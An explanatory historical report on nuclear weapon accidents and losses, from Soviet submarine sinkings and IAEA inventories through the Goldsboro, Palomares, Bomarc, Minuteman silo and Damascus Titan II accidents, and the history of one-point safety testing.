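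The expedition found no plutonium from the warheads. Reactor fuel and warheads contain different mixtures of plutonium isotopes, so the surveyors could tell a leaking reactor from a leaking weapon. The Barents Observer's *37 years on, no signs of leakage from plutonium warheads* reports the same result from a separate Russian study, which found ordinary Arctic levels of plutonium in the nearby sediment, and says the warheads are believed to be intact.

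The evidence may not support calling the warheads "intact." Samples from outside the hull show only what has escaped, and plutonium compounds dissolve so poorly that a corroding warhead might release very little. The early report of contact with seawater could therefore also be right. The *Komsomolets* is still the only one of the four for which published sampling gives evidence of what happened to the weapons.

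| Submarine | Nuclear weapons reported aboard | Nuclear material in the IAEA's 2015 table | Weapons recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-129 (1968) | 2 torpedoes, 3 ballistic missiles | 2 warheads | Probably the torpedo warheads |
| K-8 (1970) | Torpedoes, number uncertain | Reactors and warheads | None |
| K-219 (1986) | About 15 ballistic missiles with 30 or more warheads | Reactors only | None known |
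| *Komsomolets* (1989) | 2 torpedoes | Reactor only | None |

### Unconfirmed reports

The 2001 inventory also lists five Soviet accidents that it marks as not confirmed:

- a submarine in Kola Bay in 1967, involving its reactor
- a submarine with nuclear torpedoes in the Bay of Naples in January 1970
- a submarine with four nuclear weapons in the northeast Atlantic in April 1970
- a destroyer with nuclear weapons in the Black Sea in September 1974
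- a submarine with eight nuclear weapons off Kamchatka in June 1983

Some of these events did happen, but the claims about weapons are in doubt. The April 1970 entry is very likely K-8 again, since the date matches and the Bay of Biscay is part of the northeast Atlantic. The June 1983 entry looks like K-429, which sank in shallow water near its base that month. The Soviet navy raised it a few weeks later, although the inventory lists it as not recovered. Adding all five entries to the confirmed losses would therefore probably count at least one accident twice.

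The IAEA's *Inventory of Radioactive Material Resulting from Historical Dumping, Accidents and Losses* relies on official reports that governments had a chance to check. The 2001 version listed five unconfirmed Soviet cases, and the 2015 update dropped all five. The 2001 version also listed five unconfirmed American cases, all involving aircraft in the 1950s, for which Washington would neither confirm nor deny that nuclear material was involved. The 2015 update lists four of these as confirmed accidents, with notes on what the aircraft carried that match the Pentagon's published summaries. No comparable Russian summaries exist, so the update made the Soviet record shorter and the American one more detailed.

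Even the total is hard to interpret. The 2001 and 2015 versions both refer to seven accidents with the confirmed loss of one or more nuclear weapons, but neither identifies the seven, and their tables differ. For example, only the 2001 table includes the 1968 bomber crash at Thule.

The 1977 Kamchatka story has less support than any of these. In the usual version, pressure built up in a missile tube of the submarine K-171, the crew opened the hatch, and a warhead went into the sea. Dozens of ships and aircraft then searched until they recovered it. Popular lists of nuclear accidents repeat the story, but neither inventory includes it, even as unconfirmed. That is only weak evidence against it, because the 2001 inventory's section for accidents that released nothing, where a recovered warhead would belong, has only one Soviet entry, a 1961 reactor failure on the submarine K-19. The loss and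 recovery may well have happened, but there isn't enough evidence to count them as established.

Western researchers filled some of the gaps from press reports and released intelligence. William Arkin and Joshua Handler's *Naval Accidents 1945–1988* (1989) estimated that about 50 nuclear warheads were on the sea floor. Most of that total depends on how many warheads K-219 was carrying.

### Why submarines dominate the record

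A submarine that sinks on patrol is hard to keep secret. The crew is missing, other navies notice the search, and the wreck may lie in international waters. American microphones picked up sounds from K-129, and K-219 sank after three days on the surface, within easy reach of American aircraft. Norway was concerned about fisheries near the wreck of the *Komsomolets*. When the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in 2000, a Norwegian seismic network recorded two shocks, the larger of magnitude 3.5. Russia said the *Kursk* carried no nuclear warheads, and Norwegian samples taken beside it showed no unusual radioactivity.

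On land, the Soviet state controlled the territory and the press, and witnesses had good reason to keep quiet. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals. The authorities evacuated thousands of people but did not officially acknowledge the explosion until 1989. In August 1985 a reactor on the submarine K-431 exploded during refuelling at a shipyard near Vladivostok, and the Soviet public heard nothing about it for years. A state that could hide accidents of that size could surely hide a warhead that fell off a hoist or burned in a closed garrison.

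Secrecy may not fully explain the imbalance between known American and Soviet accidents. Most American accidents involved aircraft, and as far as Western analysts could tell, the Soviet Union had no routine airborne alert. A separate Soviet organization also stored many warheads away from the units that would use them. With fewer loaded flights, the Soviet Union should have had fewer crashes with bombs aboard. Nobody outside Russia can say how many fewer, because flights that moved weapons between bases were also secret.

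### Britain and the other nuclear states

In 2003 Britain's Ministry of Defence released a list of 20 accidents and incidents involving British nuclear weapons between 1960 and 1991. They include road accidents and dropped weapons, and according to the ministry none released radioactive material. In one case, in January 1987, a truck carrying nuclear bombs slid off an icy road in Wiltshire and overturned.

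Over the same 32 years the American list has 13 accidents, although the United States had tens of thousands of weapons and Britain a few hundred. The British list includes mishaps that the Pentagon would have classed as Bent Spears or Dull Swords, so the two totals count different things and do not necessarily show that British crews were more careless.

The British list is consistent with a minister's statement to Parliament in July 1982 that no incident had ever led to the loss of a British nuclear weapon or to radioactive contamination. Some people had suggested that the destroyer HMS *Sheffield*, hit by an Argentine missile that May in the Falklands War, sank with nuclear weapons aboard. The ministry did not publicly acknowledge until 2003 that ships of the Falklands task force had carried nuclear depth charges, and it maintained that none was lost.

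Much less is public about the other nuclear states. The only French accidents in the agency's inventories involve civilian cargo ships, and China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have no entries. In February 2009 two submarines built to carry nuclear missiles, the French *Le Triomphant* and the British *Vanguard*, collided in the Atlantic. The French navy first suggested that its submarine had hit a drifting container. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. No nuclear weapon was destroyed or lost in either event, and both became public partly because another country was involved.

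### Whether a Soviet rate can be estimated

The Soviet and American records cannot be compared for accidents of all kinds, because the Soviet record is too incomplete. Four confirmed losses over the four decades of the Soviet arsenal come to about one accident every ten years, against roughly one a year on the American list, which would make the Soviet Union ten times safer. Submarine losses, the one category in which both records are fairly complete, show the opposite. Between 1968 and 1989 the Soviet navy lost four submarines with nuclear weapons aboard and the US Navy lost one, the *Scorpion*. Western analysts also believed that Soviet submarines spent much less of their time at sea, which would make the gap per patrol wider still.

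That four-to-one ratio is a poor guide to other kinds of accident. It is based on five sinkings and is weak evidence about bombers, missile silos or trucks. Applying it to everything would imply more than 120 Soviet accidents. Scaling by arsenal size is no more reliable, because most American accidents happened before 1969, when the Soviet stockpile was still much smaller than the American one.

Any worldwide count is almost certainly too low because data are missing. Adding the four Soviet losses to the American 32 gives 36 accidents, 89 percent of them American, although the Soviet arsenal became the larger one in the late 1970s. A disproportionate share of the known foreign accidents happened at sea, so the record contains little about any that happened in foreign depots or on foreign roads.

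An accidental nuclear explosion would have been much harder to hide than an accident without one. Western governments watched for Soviet tests using seismometers and sampled the air for fallout, so only a very small explosion, or one near a test site, could plausibly have escaped notice. The worldwide count of zero accidental nuclear detonations is therefore probably accurate or nearly so, but there have probably been more accidents that could have caused one than any published list shows.

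## Goldsboro, 1961: how close two bombs came to a nuclear explosion

Early on January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over farmland north of Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out of it. Neither produced a nuclear explosion. It is probably the best-known American near miss. Outsiders can trace what happened part by part because Sandia engineers examined the remains of both bombs and the government has since released much of what they wrote.

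The bombs were sealed-pit Mark 39s with a yield of about 3.8 megatons each, about 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). The Mark 39 was designed to explode on contact with the ground, which produces heavy fallout. In *The final switch*, the historian of science Wellerstein (2013) estimated that fallout could have reached fatal levels over nearly a thousand square miles and hazardous levels over tens of thousands.

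### The crash

The bomber was on airborne alert from Seymour Johnson Air Force Base with eight men aboard. H. D. Bickelman, Sandia's representative among the investigators, described the flight in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961). During a refueling over the Atlantic, the tanker crew saw fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The base told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off fuel, but the leak became a rupture and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. The base then called it in to land.

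At about 10,000 feet, the pilot began a practice approach, the usual way to check whether a damaged aircraft is controllable, and lost control. All or part of a wing apparently came off. Five of the crew survived and three died. The survivors reported that both bombs were still aboard when they left, with every switch in its normal safe position.

The empty aircraft broke up at around 9,000 feet. Bomb 1 left the rear bomb bay at about that height, and bomb 2 left the forward bay much lower.

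Specialists from Albuquerque arrived that night, after a bomb disposal team had taken bomb 1 apart. Bomb 2 was underground, and diggers worked for days in a crater that kept filling with water. The investigators therefore had a nearly complete set of parts from bomb 1 and a damaged, partial set from bomb 2.

### How a Mark 39 was supposed to fire

In an attack, a parachute would slow the bomb so that the aircraft could get away. The crew had to complete the first two stages of the firing sequence before release, and the fall then triggered a series of further steps.

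1. **Safing pins.** Arming rods stick out of the bomb, and safing pins hold them in place. The crew pulls the pins out with a lanyard that runs to the cockpit.
2. **Cockpit controls.** The pilot operates a readiness switch, which lets the navigator send a 28-volt signal to the arm/safe switch inside the bomb. The signal moves that switch from "safe" to "arm".
3. **Arming rods.** As the bomb drops out of the bay, the rods pull free.
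4. **Pulse generator.** The movement of the rods sets off a small generator that gives a single pulse of electricity.
5. **Low-voltage battery and timer.** The pulse activates a low-voltage thermal battery, which supplies no power until heat sets it going, and starts a 42-second timer. The parachute opens.
6. **Pressure switch.** When the bomb has fallen far enough, the change in air pressure closes this switch, and current from the battery reaches the arm/safe switch.
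7. **Arm/safe switch.** At "arm", the switch passes the current on to a rotary switch, which connects the high-voltage battery to the firing unit. At "safe", the current stops there.
8. **High-voltage battery.** When the timer runs out, it activates a second thermal battery, which reaches 2,500 volts within a second or two and charges the firing unit.
9. **Crush switch.** The nose hits the ground, the crush switch closes, and the firing unit discharges into all the detonators at once.

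From step 3 onward, only the arm/safe switch depended on a human decision. The rods, timer, pressure switch and crush switch responded to a falling bomb in the same way whether a crew had released it over a target or the aircraft had lost a wing over North Carolina. They helped keep a bomb from exploding while it was still in the aircraft, but offered little protection in a midair breakup.

### What happened inside each bomb

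| Step | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | Came out during the breakup | Came out during the breakup |
| Arming signal from the cockpit | None | None |
| Arming rods | Pulled free | Pulled free |
| Pulse generator | Operated | Operated |
| Low-voltage battery | Activated | Activated |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| 42-second timer | Ran to the end | Stopped at impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
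| Pressure switch | All contacts closed | Two contacts closed |
| Arm/safe switch | Stayed at "safe" | At "safe" when released; impact turned the indicator to "arm" but broke the contacts |
| High-voltage battery | Activated | Did not activate |
| Firing unit | Never charged | Never charged |
| Crush switch | Crushed | Crushed |

Bomb 1 landed upright, with its nose about 18 inches into sandy soil and its parachute in the trees. The holes for the safing pins were undamaged, so Bickelman inferred that the pins had slid out lengthwise, much as if a crew member had pulled them. He thought the aircraft's breakup had tugged on the lanyard, whose far end was fixed in the pilots' compartment. After that the bomb went through the normal sequence. The high-voltage battery was live when the nose hit the ground, but the firing unit was uncharged because the arm/safe switch had kept the circuit open.

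The rotary switch in step 7 was also at "safe", but it was a weak second barrier because it would have turned as soon as the arm/safe switch let current through. The two switches would probably have failed together.

Bomb 2 fell for less time than Bomb 1. Bickelman estimated from its timer that it left its rack at only 2,000 to 3,000 feet, though he cautioned that nobody knew how fast it was already moving. The mechanism that deploys the parachute operated, but the parachute did not open, and he could not explain why. The bomb buried itself in the ground and broke apart.

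Diggers recovered the buried bomb's arm/safe switch several days after the crash. Jack ReVelle, one of the bomb disposal officers, recalled in 2013 that his sergeant told him they had found the switch and that it was "on arm". The Atomic Energy Commission's observer wrote that he and his colleagues wondered why the bomb had been a dud. Tests showed that the switch was electrically neither armed nor safe. The impact had turned the drum that shows the setting and had torn the moving parts away from the contacts. As far as Sandia could tell, the contacts had never reached the "arm" position.

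Bomb 2 could not have produced a nuclear yield even with a working switch set to "arm", because its high-voltage battery never came on. The battery might not have come on even with a parachute. A crew had to release a Mark 39 at least 3,500 feet above the target with a parachute, or from 35,000 feet without one, to give the timer long enough to run.

Bomb 1 came closer to exploding than bomb 2, though it looked almost undamaged. The word "arm" on the recovered switch has misled many people about this. The National Security Archive at first took one of the 1961 reports to mean that bomb 2 had come closest, and corrected itself two days later after hearing from Eric Schlosser.

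### The switch in the bomb and the controls in the cockpit

Accounts of the accident also confuse the arm/safe switch with the equipment that set it. The switch, which Sandia labeled MC-772, was inside the bomb. The T-249 was a control box at the navigator's station in the aircraft. In its 2014 and 2022 summaries, the National Security Archive credited the T-249 with preventing the explosion of bomb 1. The T-249 could not have prevented it directly, because once the bomb had left the aircraft, only the switch inside it could interrupt the circuit.

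Safety rules for these flights required the crew to keep both the T-249 and the T-380, the pilot's readiness switch, sealed in the safe position. Engineers had added the T-380 because the T-249 alone made it "too easy to arm a bomb", as William Stevens wrote in his history of the safety effort. With both fitted, arming took two people. The crash badly burned the navigator's compartment, and investigators recovered only fragments of the T-249. Bickelman could not tell from them how it had been set, but he assumed that both controls had been at safe because the condition of the bombs suggested it.

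Seals and a two-person rule protect against a crew member who arms a bomb by mistake or without orders, but not against a stray voltage on the wire between the control box and the bomb. R. N. Brodie, who reviewed the weapons safety program for Sandia in 1987, pointed out that any source of 28 volts could run the switch's motor. He asked how anyone could argue that, in a severe accident, such a voltage would never reach a wire that might be tens of feet long.

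### Whether bomb 2's high explosive detonated

Brodie's review also conflicts with the 1961 reports. In the passage Wellerstein reproduces, Brodie wrote that bomb 2 "experienced HE [high explosive] detonation upon impact", and Wellerstein repeated the claim. According to Bickelman, neither bomb detonated.

Bickelman, who was at the site, is almost certainly right that there was no one-point detonation. He explains that the first people to reach the hole, which was about five feet deep and nine feet across, assumed that one had made it. Specialists spent much of the next morning looking for signs of one. Over the following days, diggers found the bomb's parts in the hole, in positions and conditions that Bickelman considered incompatible with a detonation. At the end of January they reached the first stage, which contains the high explosive, about 20 feet down. Some of the explosive had crumbled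 out of its casing, but it had not detonated.

The size of the hole fits this account. When a bomb fell near Kirtland in 1957 and its high explosive detonated, it left a crater 25 feet across, though that was a different and larger weapon, so the comparison is rough. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*, which draws partly on Atomic Energy Commission papers, also describes bomb 2 as breaking up without an explosion and reports no detectable radiation in the area.

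Brodie also wrote, incorrectly, that the breakup pulled the safing pin from only one of the bombs. In bomb 2, the arming rods had come out, the low-voltage battery had activated and the timer had started, none of which should have happened with the pins in place. Brodie was writing 26 years later about a whole program, and may have repeated the first impression of the people at the scene. His account of bomb 1 agrees with the 1961 reports, and the argument about how close the accident came to a nuclear explosion depends on that bomb.

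The second stage of bomb 2, which contains enriched uranium, is still in the ground because it sank too deep in waterlogged soil to recover. In 1962 the government paid the landowner $1,000 for an easement that forbids digging more than five feet down.

### Two readings of bomb 1

In Sandia's first assessment, Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs had "behaved in a normal manner" and that the arm/safe switch, "the primary safing device", had prevented the full operation of bomb 1. This was accurate as an engineering finding, because the switch was designed to prevent an explosion unless a crew armed the bomb, no crew had armed it, and the bomb did not explode.

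J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, in Sandia's other report of February 1961, were less satisfied. They agreed that the arm/safe switch had done its job. But the pins were supposed to stop the sequence from starting at all, and de Montmollin and Hoagland concluded that nobody could rely on pins attached to a lanyard in this kind of accident. The lanyards had pulled the pins out. (General Power of the Strategic Air Command had wanted to get rid of the lanyards in 1959, though for operational reasons, according to the National Security Archive.)

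In 1969, Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, reached the harsher conclusion that the Mark 39 Mod 2 was not safe enough for airborne alert. His memo, "Goldsboro Revisited", corrected a popular account that had overstated the bombs' yield, among other errors, but he still judged that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a catastrophe. He thought it credible that a short circuit during a midair breakup could send current down the arming line, which could have led to a nuclear explosion.

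Bickelman and Jones disagree more about which question to ask than about what happened. Bickelman asked whether each part had behaved as it should, given that the bomb left the aircraft with its switch at "safe". Jones asked how confident anyone should have been that the switch would be at "safe" when the bomb left, and would stay in that position.

The switch's record supports Jones's view. In a film Sandia made for its own staff, the engineer Charlie Burks says there had been "some 30-some incidents" in which a ready/safe switch, another name for the same kind of device, operated inadvertently. Wellerstein, who transcribed part of the film, stresses that the speakers were weapons engineers, not activists. Brodie wrote that stray currents had moved these switches to "arm" many times, and that if this had happened to bomb 1 before the aircraft broke up, it would have caused a nuclear detonation.

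The odds for Goldsboro are hard to estimate from thirty-odd cases, because Burks doesn't give dates, bomb types or the number of switches in service. With thousands of bombs in the arsenal, the chance that a given bomb had an armed switch on a particular night was presumably small. The cases also bear more directly on Brodie's scenario than on Jones's. A switch that ran before the breakup is the fault that engineers had already seen, and a crew might have noticed it, since the T-249 monitored the bombs as well as controlling them. A short circuit during the breakup would have been rarer, but nobody could have noticed or reversed it.

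Some retellings go further than either man did and suggest that the switch nearly failed. The 1961 reports contain no sign that a stray voltage reached the switch in bomb 1 or that it began to turn. They establish that only one barrier remained and that it held. It is also misleading to count every part that operated as a failed safety device, because most were sensors built to operate in a fall. A single event defeated the safeguards that did fail, which were the rack that held the bomb and the pins that held the rods.

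Even so, Jones's conclusion seems a better guide to the danger. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs had reassured people by pointing to four separate control mechanisms. Having four is reassuring only if they fail independently, and at Goldsboro one structural failure took the bomb through most of the sequence in under a minute. Stevens said in the Sandia film that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that "all but one switch operated".

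### The modification that had not reached these bombs

Alt 197, a modification approved in January 1960, replaced the arm/safe switch with a model that also kept the low-voltage battery from activating while the switch was at "safe". A bomb that fell by accident would then have had no battery power for a short circuit to misdirect, and the pins and lanyards would have been unnecessary. A year after Alt 197 was approved, technicians had made three other alterations to each of the Goldsboro bombs but not that one.

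De Montmollin and Hoagland urged the Air Force to apply the modification quickly to the related bombs on airborne alert. After the crash, the remaining unmodified Mark 39 Mod 2s came off deployment until technicians could modify them. The wider effort to make weapons safe in accidents took much longer.

Another accident tested Alt 197 within weeks. In March 1961 a B-52 carrying two Mark 39s with the new switch crashed near Yuba City, California. Both switches were at "safe", yet the low-voltage battery in one bomb activated. The Defense Atomic Support Agency thought a short in a cable had probably let the pulse from the generator bypass the switch, and suspected that the impact with the ground had produced the pulse.

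Yuba City was less dangerous than Goldsboro because the pulse apparently came on impact and the rest of the sequence had not run. But it is the best evidence that Jones's concern was realistic. Eight years before he wrote, a short circuit had probably carried current around an arm/safe switch in a crashed bomb of the same type. The current happened to reach a battery rather than the line that would have armed the weapon.

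### McNamara's two crashes

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had reached a similar view by January 1963. At a meeting of Defense and State Department officials, he argued against giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, partly because of the risk of accidents. According to the notes, which Wellerstein quotes, he said the country had twice escaped a nuclear explosion, in crashes in North Carolina and Texas, "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross".

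For North Carolina, this is a fair layman's description of the short circuit that worried Jones. The Texas crash is harder to identify, but Schlosser thinks McNamara meant a B-47 lost near Dyess Air Force Base in November 1958. The bomber was carrying a sealed-pit Mark 39 when it caught fire on takeoff. Three of its four crew members got out, and the bomb's high explosive detonated without a nuclear yield.

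If McNamara meant the Dyess crash, his remark about wires doesn't fit it well. A bomb that goes down with its aircraft just after takeoff is unlikely to go through a firing sequence like the one at Goldsboro. The danger at Dyess was that the weapon might not be one-point safe, which has nothing to do with wiring. McNamara or the note-taker may have merged two different hazards. He could also have meant another accident, but the Air Force has released nothing about any other crash in Texas before 1963 that involved a sealed-pit weapon.

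## Fire and impact: Palomares, Damascus and other accidents

An arm/safe switch doesn't protect against an accident like the 1958 Dyess crash, where fire or impact sets off the high explosive without the firing system. Whether this produces any nuclear yield depends on how the designers shaped the core and the explosive around it.

Explosive in a fire behaves unpredictably. At Fairfield-Suisun in 1950 it detonated after 12 to 15 minutes. The Pentagon summaries that the Center for Defense Information reprinted describe two fires with different outcomes. In October 1957 a B-47 crashed just after takeoff from Homestead Air Force Base in Florida. Its bomb burned and smoldered for about four hours, and two weak, partial detonations of the explosive left about half the weapon. At Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana in July 1959, fire destroyed a transport aircraft and a bomb aboard it, but the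 explosive never detonated.

Impact can also set off a bomb's conventional explosive. In March 1958 a B-47 crew accidentally dropped a bomb on Walter Gregg's garden in Mars Bluff, South Carolina. The explosion dug a crater 60 to 70 feet across, wrecked his house, slightly injured him and five relatives, and damaged five other houses and a church. The bomb had no nuclear capsule, so a nuclear yield was impossible. Afterwards the Air Force told crews to lock their bombs in. According to the Center, this made accidental drops less likely but crashes more dangerous.

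### One-point safety

A weapon is one-point safe if setting off its high explosive at any single point produces almost no nuclear yield. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August 2026, requires that the probability of such a detonation producing a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT not exceed one in a million. By comparison, one small warhead that the United States tested in 1957 contained about 100 pounds of high explosive.

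The one-in-a-million figure is the chance of a nuclear explosion once a weapon's conventional explosive has gone off, not the chance per weapon or per year. Designers infer it from calculations and a limited number of experiments, because measuring it directly would take millions of trials.

The order also requires weapons to be "inherently one-point safe", meaning without the help of a safing device. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) had the same rule. The W47, the warhead on the Navy's first Polaris missiles, shows why. By most accounts its core was not safe on its own, so designers added a safing device, a neutron-absorbing wire inside the core that a motor was supposed to pull out as the warhead armed. The wire became brittle with age and could jam, and the laboratories came to fear that many of the warheads would be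 duds.

Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, initially considered accepting an accidental nuclear explosion no bigger than the blast of the ordinary bombs an aircraft could carry. The physicist Raemer Schreiber favored this limit as workable. A deliberately pessimistic calculation for one design exceeded that limit, giving about 100 tons from a single point of detonation. The United States adopted a far stricter standard, which the Nevada National Security Site (2023), the former test site, describes as no detectable release of nuclear energy, or "zero yield".

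### What the tests found

The Atomic Energy Commission tested whether designs met the standard by building devices and setting off their explosive at one point. It ran 33 safety experiments in Nevada between 1955 and 1958. Of these, 32 tested whether an accident could cause a nuclear detonation, and one spread plutonium over a measured area to study its effects. Ten of the 33 had no measurable nuclear yield.

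The timing of neutrons complicates such a test. An uneven explosion may squeeze the core enough to allow a chain reaction for only an instant. If no neutron arrives in that instant, no reaction starts, and an unsafe design could pass by luck. The testers therefore added neutron sources to make a reaction start if one was possible.

| Test | Device | Nuclear yield, in TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
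| Project 56 No. 4, January 1956 | Prototype first stage of the W28 hydrogen weapon | 10 to 100 tons |
| Pascal-A, July 1957 | A 65-pound device with a plutonium core | 55 tons |
| Coulomb-C, December 1957 | A Los Alamos device planned for the next test series | 500 tons |

The W28 prototype is the most relevant to the accidents that followed because the bombs at Palomares belonged to the same family. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website on nuclear weapons history, the prototype was basically identical to a device tested the previous November, but had six neutron sources instead of three. Designers evidently changed the weapon before it entered service.

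Pascal-A was the worst surprise. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives a predicted yield of one or two pounds, and the actual yield was at least 50,000 times that. Some accounts treat Coulomb-C's 500-ton yield as unexpected, but the Nuclear Weapon Archive calls the test a deliberate overtest. If that is right, the test shows how much yield a single-point explosion can produce, not that a design failed.

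A moratorium on nuclear tests began in late 1958, just as sealed-pit weapons were spreading through the arsenal. Thorn and Westervelt's *Hydronuclear Experiments* describes how Los Alamos continued with experiments small enough to comply with the moratorium. Some stayed below the point where a chain reaction sustains itself, others went very slightly over it, and a few released an insignificant amount of fission energy. The experiments revealed one-point safety problems in some weapon systems of the time. Thorn and Westervelt say designers could not make some of the necessary changes until full testing resumed at the end of 1961. The United States therefore had weapons with a known fault and no complete remedy for up to three years.

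Accidents have tested one-point safety only a few times. Of the ten official accidents in which high explosive detonated, eight involved no weapon with a core in it. The other two were Dyess, where the explosive in one bomb detonated, and Palomares, where it detonated in two. If the Center is right that the explosive in all four bombs detonated in the 1968 crash at Thule, Greenland, the total is seven weapons. None gave a nuclear yield, but seven cases are too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in ten.

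### The Bomarc fire, 1960

On June 7, 1960, a Bomarc, a nuclear-armed anti-aircraft missile, stood in its shelter in New Jersey, ready to launch within two minutes, when a tank of high-pressure helium exploded and ruptured the missile's fuel tanks. The *New York Times*, as quoted by the Center for Defense Information, reported that the missile burned for 45 minutes and that the warhead apparently dropped into the molten remains. The fire destroyed the warhead, but its high explosive did not detonate.

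The Pentagon said the nuclear safety devices "acted as designed". That may be true of the firing circuit, but none of those devices kept the high explosive from detonating. Explosive of this kind sometimes burns and sometimes explodes, and it was largely a matter of circumstance that this time it burned. If it had exploded, the next barrier to a nuclear detonation would have been the weapon's one-point safety. The fire happened during the test moratorium, and the published record does not identify which weapons Los Alamos had found deficient in this respect.

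The firefighters' water carried contamination into a strip about 100 feet long beside the shelter. They had little choice but to use water, because cooling the explosive was the best way to prevent a detonation, which would have spread far more contamination. The *Times* attributed the radiation to a slightly radioactive magnesium alloy in the weapon, but the lasting problem was plutonium. The Air Force covered the worst-affected area with concrete, and in the early 2000s had the contaminated soil dug up and taken to a disposal site in Utah.

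### The Minuteman warhead that fell down its silo, 1964

On December 5, 1964, two airmen went to a Minuteman I silo near Vale, South Dakota, to repair its security alarm. The missile was on alert with a 1.2-megaton warhead. According to a Sandia report that the National Security Archive republished, they repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse, which fired a small retrorocket below the reentry vehicle, the cone that protects the warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. Such rockets push the spent third stage away from the cone during flight. The blast knocked the cone loose, and it fell about 75 feet to the silo floor.

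The warhead's safety devices kept it from arming, as intended, because they did not detect the sequence of events that a real flight produces. By luck, the impact also tore off the section that contained the batteries, leaving the warhead without power, though the safety devices may well have been enough on their own. Investigators found no reason to suspect that any of the warhead's electrical parts had operated.

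Early reports described the explosive as "fractured", and it might have exploded in the silo. Later examination found no cracks and no deformation of the core. Such damage matters because engineers establish one-point safety for a weapon in its normal shape, and a crushed core or shifted explosive may behave differently. The U.S. Department of Energy order therefore separately requires designs to rule out an accidental chain reaction in credible accidents.

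The fall had not caused an explosion, but the recovery might have. The Air Force had asked the weapons laboratories for help, but it was ready to move the reentry vehicle without them. An official of the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California advised the Air Force to wait for people who knew the design. R. K. Petersen of Sandia wanted the cone electrically isolated from the crane, because rocket engineers feared that static electricity might discharge into the cone and set something off. The team lifted it out in a nylon cargo net and drove it to Ellsworth Air Force Base.

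Sandia's report concluded that a poor procedure might have left the warhead "in a more critical state" even without detonating it. It recommended that laboratory experts go to an accident at the first sign of trouble, even if uninvited. The recovery ended safely because of a judgment made on the spot, not a rule requiring the Air Force to wait.

### Palomares, 1966

On January 17, 1966, a B-52 returning from an airborne alert mission met a KC-135 tanker about 30,000 feet above the Spanish coast. The Air Force had not released its report on the cause, but in the most widely held account, given by the Center for Defense Information, the tanker's refueling boom missed the bomber's fuel receptacle and tore open the top of its fuselage. The bomber broke apart and the tanker's fuel caught fire. All four men in the tanker and three of the seven in the bomber died. Wreckage fell across about 100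 square miles of land and sea.

Four hydrogen bombs fell out. The Center believed their yield was 20 to 25 megatons, which is far too high. They were Mark 28s, the same type as the bombs at Thule, for which the Center itself gives 1.1 megatons. Three came down on land around the village of Palomares and one in the Mediterranean. The high explosive in two of them detonated when they hit the ground. Accounts that give three probably include the third bomb that fell on land, which landed more or less intact. By most accounts, the two that exploded were those whose parachutes did not slow them properly.

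One-point safety held at Palomares because of the weapons' design. The two bombs that exploded were sealed-pit weapons with their cores in place, and an impact set off the high explosive in each. Had the Mark 28 gone into service with the prototype first stage of January 1956, a yield of tens of tons would have been possible in a Spanish village. The undamaged bombs survived intact more because of circumstance than design, since their parachutes opened during an unplanned breakup. The Pentagon's summary does not describe how far any of the bombs got through its firing sequence.

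Finding and recovering the bomb that fell in the sea took 80 days, 33 Navy ships and about 3,000 sailors. A local fisherman, Francisco Simó Orts, had seen it fall under its parachute, and his account helped narrow the search. After two weeks of diving, the small submarine *Alvin* found the bomb wrapped in its parachute on a steep slope about 2,500 feet down. Several attempts to raise it failed before the Navy brought it up on April 7, dented but with no known leak.

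The contamination on land has lasted much longer. Most later accounts put the affected area at a little over two square kilometres, including tomato fields. American troops shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, which the Pentagon called "slightly contaminated", to South Carolina. Other estimates are as high as 1,750 tons. The troops plowed a much larger area instead, which diluted and buried the plutonium but did not remove it. By 1969 an American commission had paid about $600,000 on 522 claims from residents. The United States also gave the village a desalination plant that cost about $200,000.

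Decades later, Spanish surveys found that the clean-up had left more plutonium than people had assumed, and the government fenced off the worst plots. Spain estimates that about 50,000 cubic metres of soil still need treatment. In October 2015 the Spanish and US governments signed a non-binding statement of intent to clean up further and move the soil to the United States. Ten years later no shipment was known to have begun. The case is harder to close than most, partly because a small amount of plutonium, perhaps half a kilogram, is mixed into a very large volume of soil.

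Roughly 1,600 American servicemen took part in the clean-up, many of them with little protective equipment. For decades, those who later fell ill had to show that their radiation dose could have caused the illness, and their claims depended on Air Force estimates that they disputed. Victor Skaar, who had served at Palomares, challenged those estimates in a class action. In 2022 Congress partly bypassed the dispute with the PACT Act, under which the government presumes that radiation caused certain cancers in veterans of the Palomares and Thule clean-ups. New claims for those cancers now require proof of service instead of proof of dose. Veterans with other illnesses still have to argue over how much plutonium they inhaled.

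### Damascus, 1980

The Titan II was the largest American missile and carried a 9-megaton warhead. Its fuel and its oxidizer, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, ignite when they touch. The missile held both in tanks one above the other, so a leak from either could destroy it. On the evening of September 18, 1980, an airman doing maintenance in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. It rolled off a work platform, fell toward the bottom of the silo, bounced and punctured a fuel tank in the missile's first stage.

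Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* reconstructs the next eight and a half hours. The missile depended on pressure in its tanks to stay rigid. As fuel drained and the pressure fell, the lower tank might collapse and drop the full oxidizer tank above it into a silo full of fuel vapor. The launch crew evacuated the underground control center early in the night, which protected them but left nobody at the gauges and controls. Officers at Little Rock and at Strategic Air Command headquarters in Omaha, along with staff at the missile's manufacturer, then debated by telephone, with less and less information, whether to vent the silo, wait or send people in.

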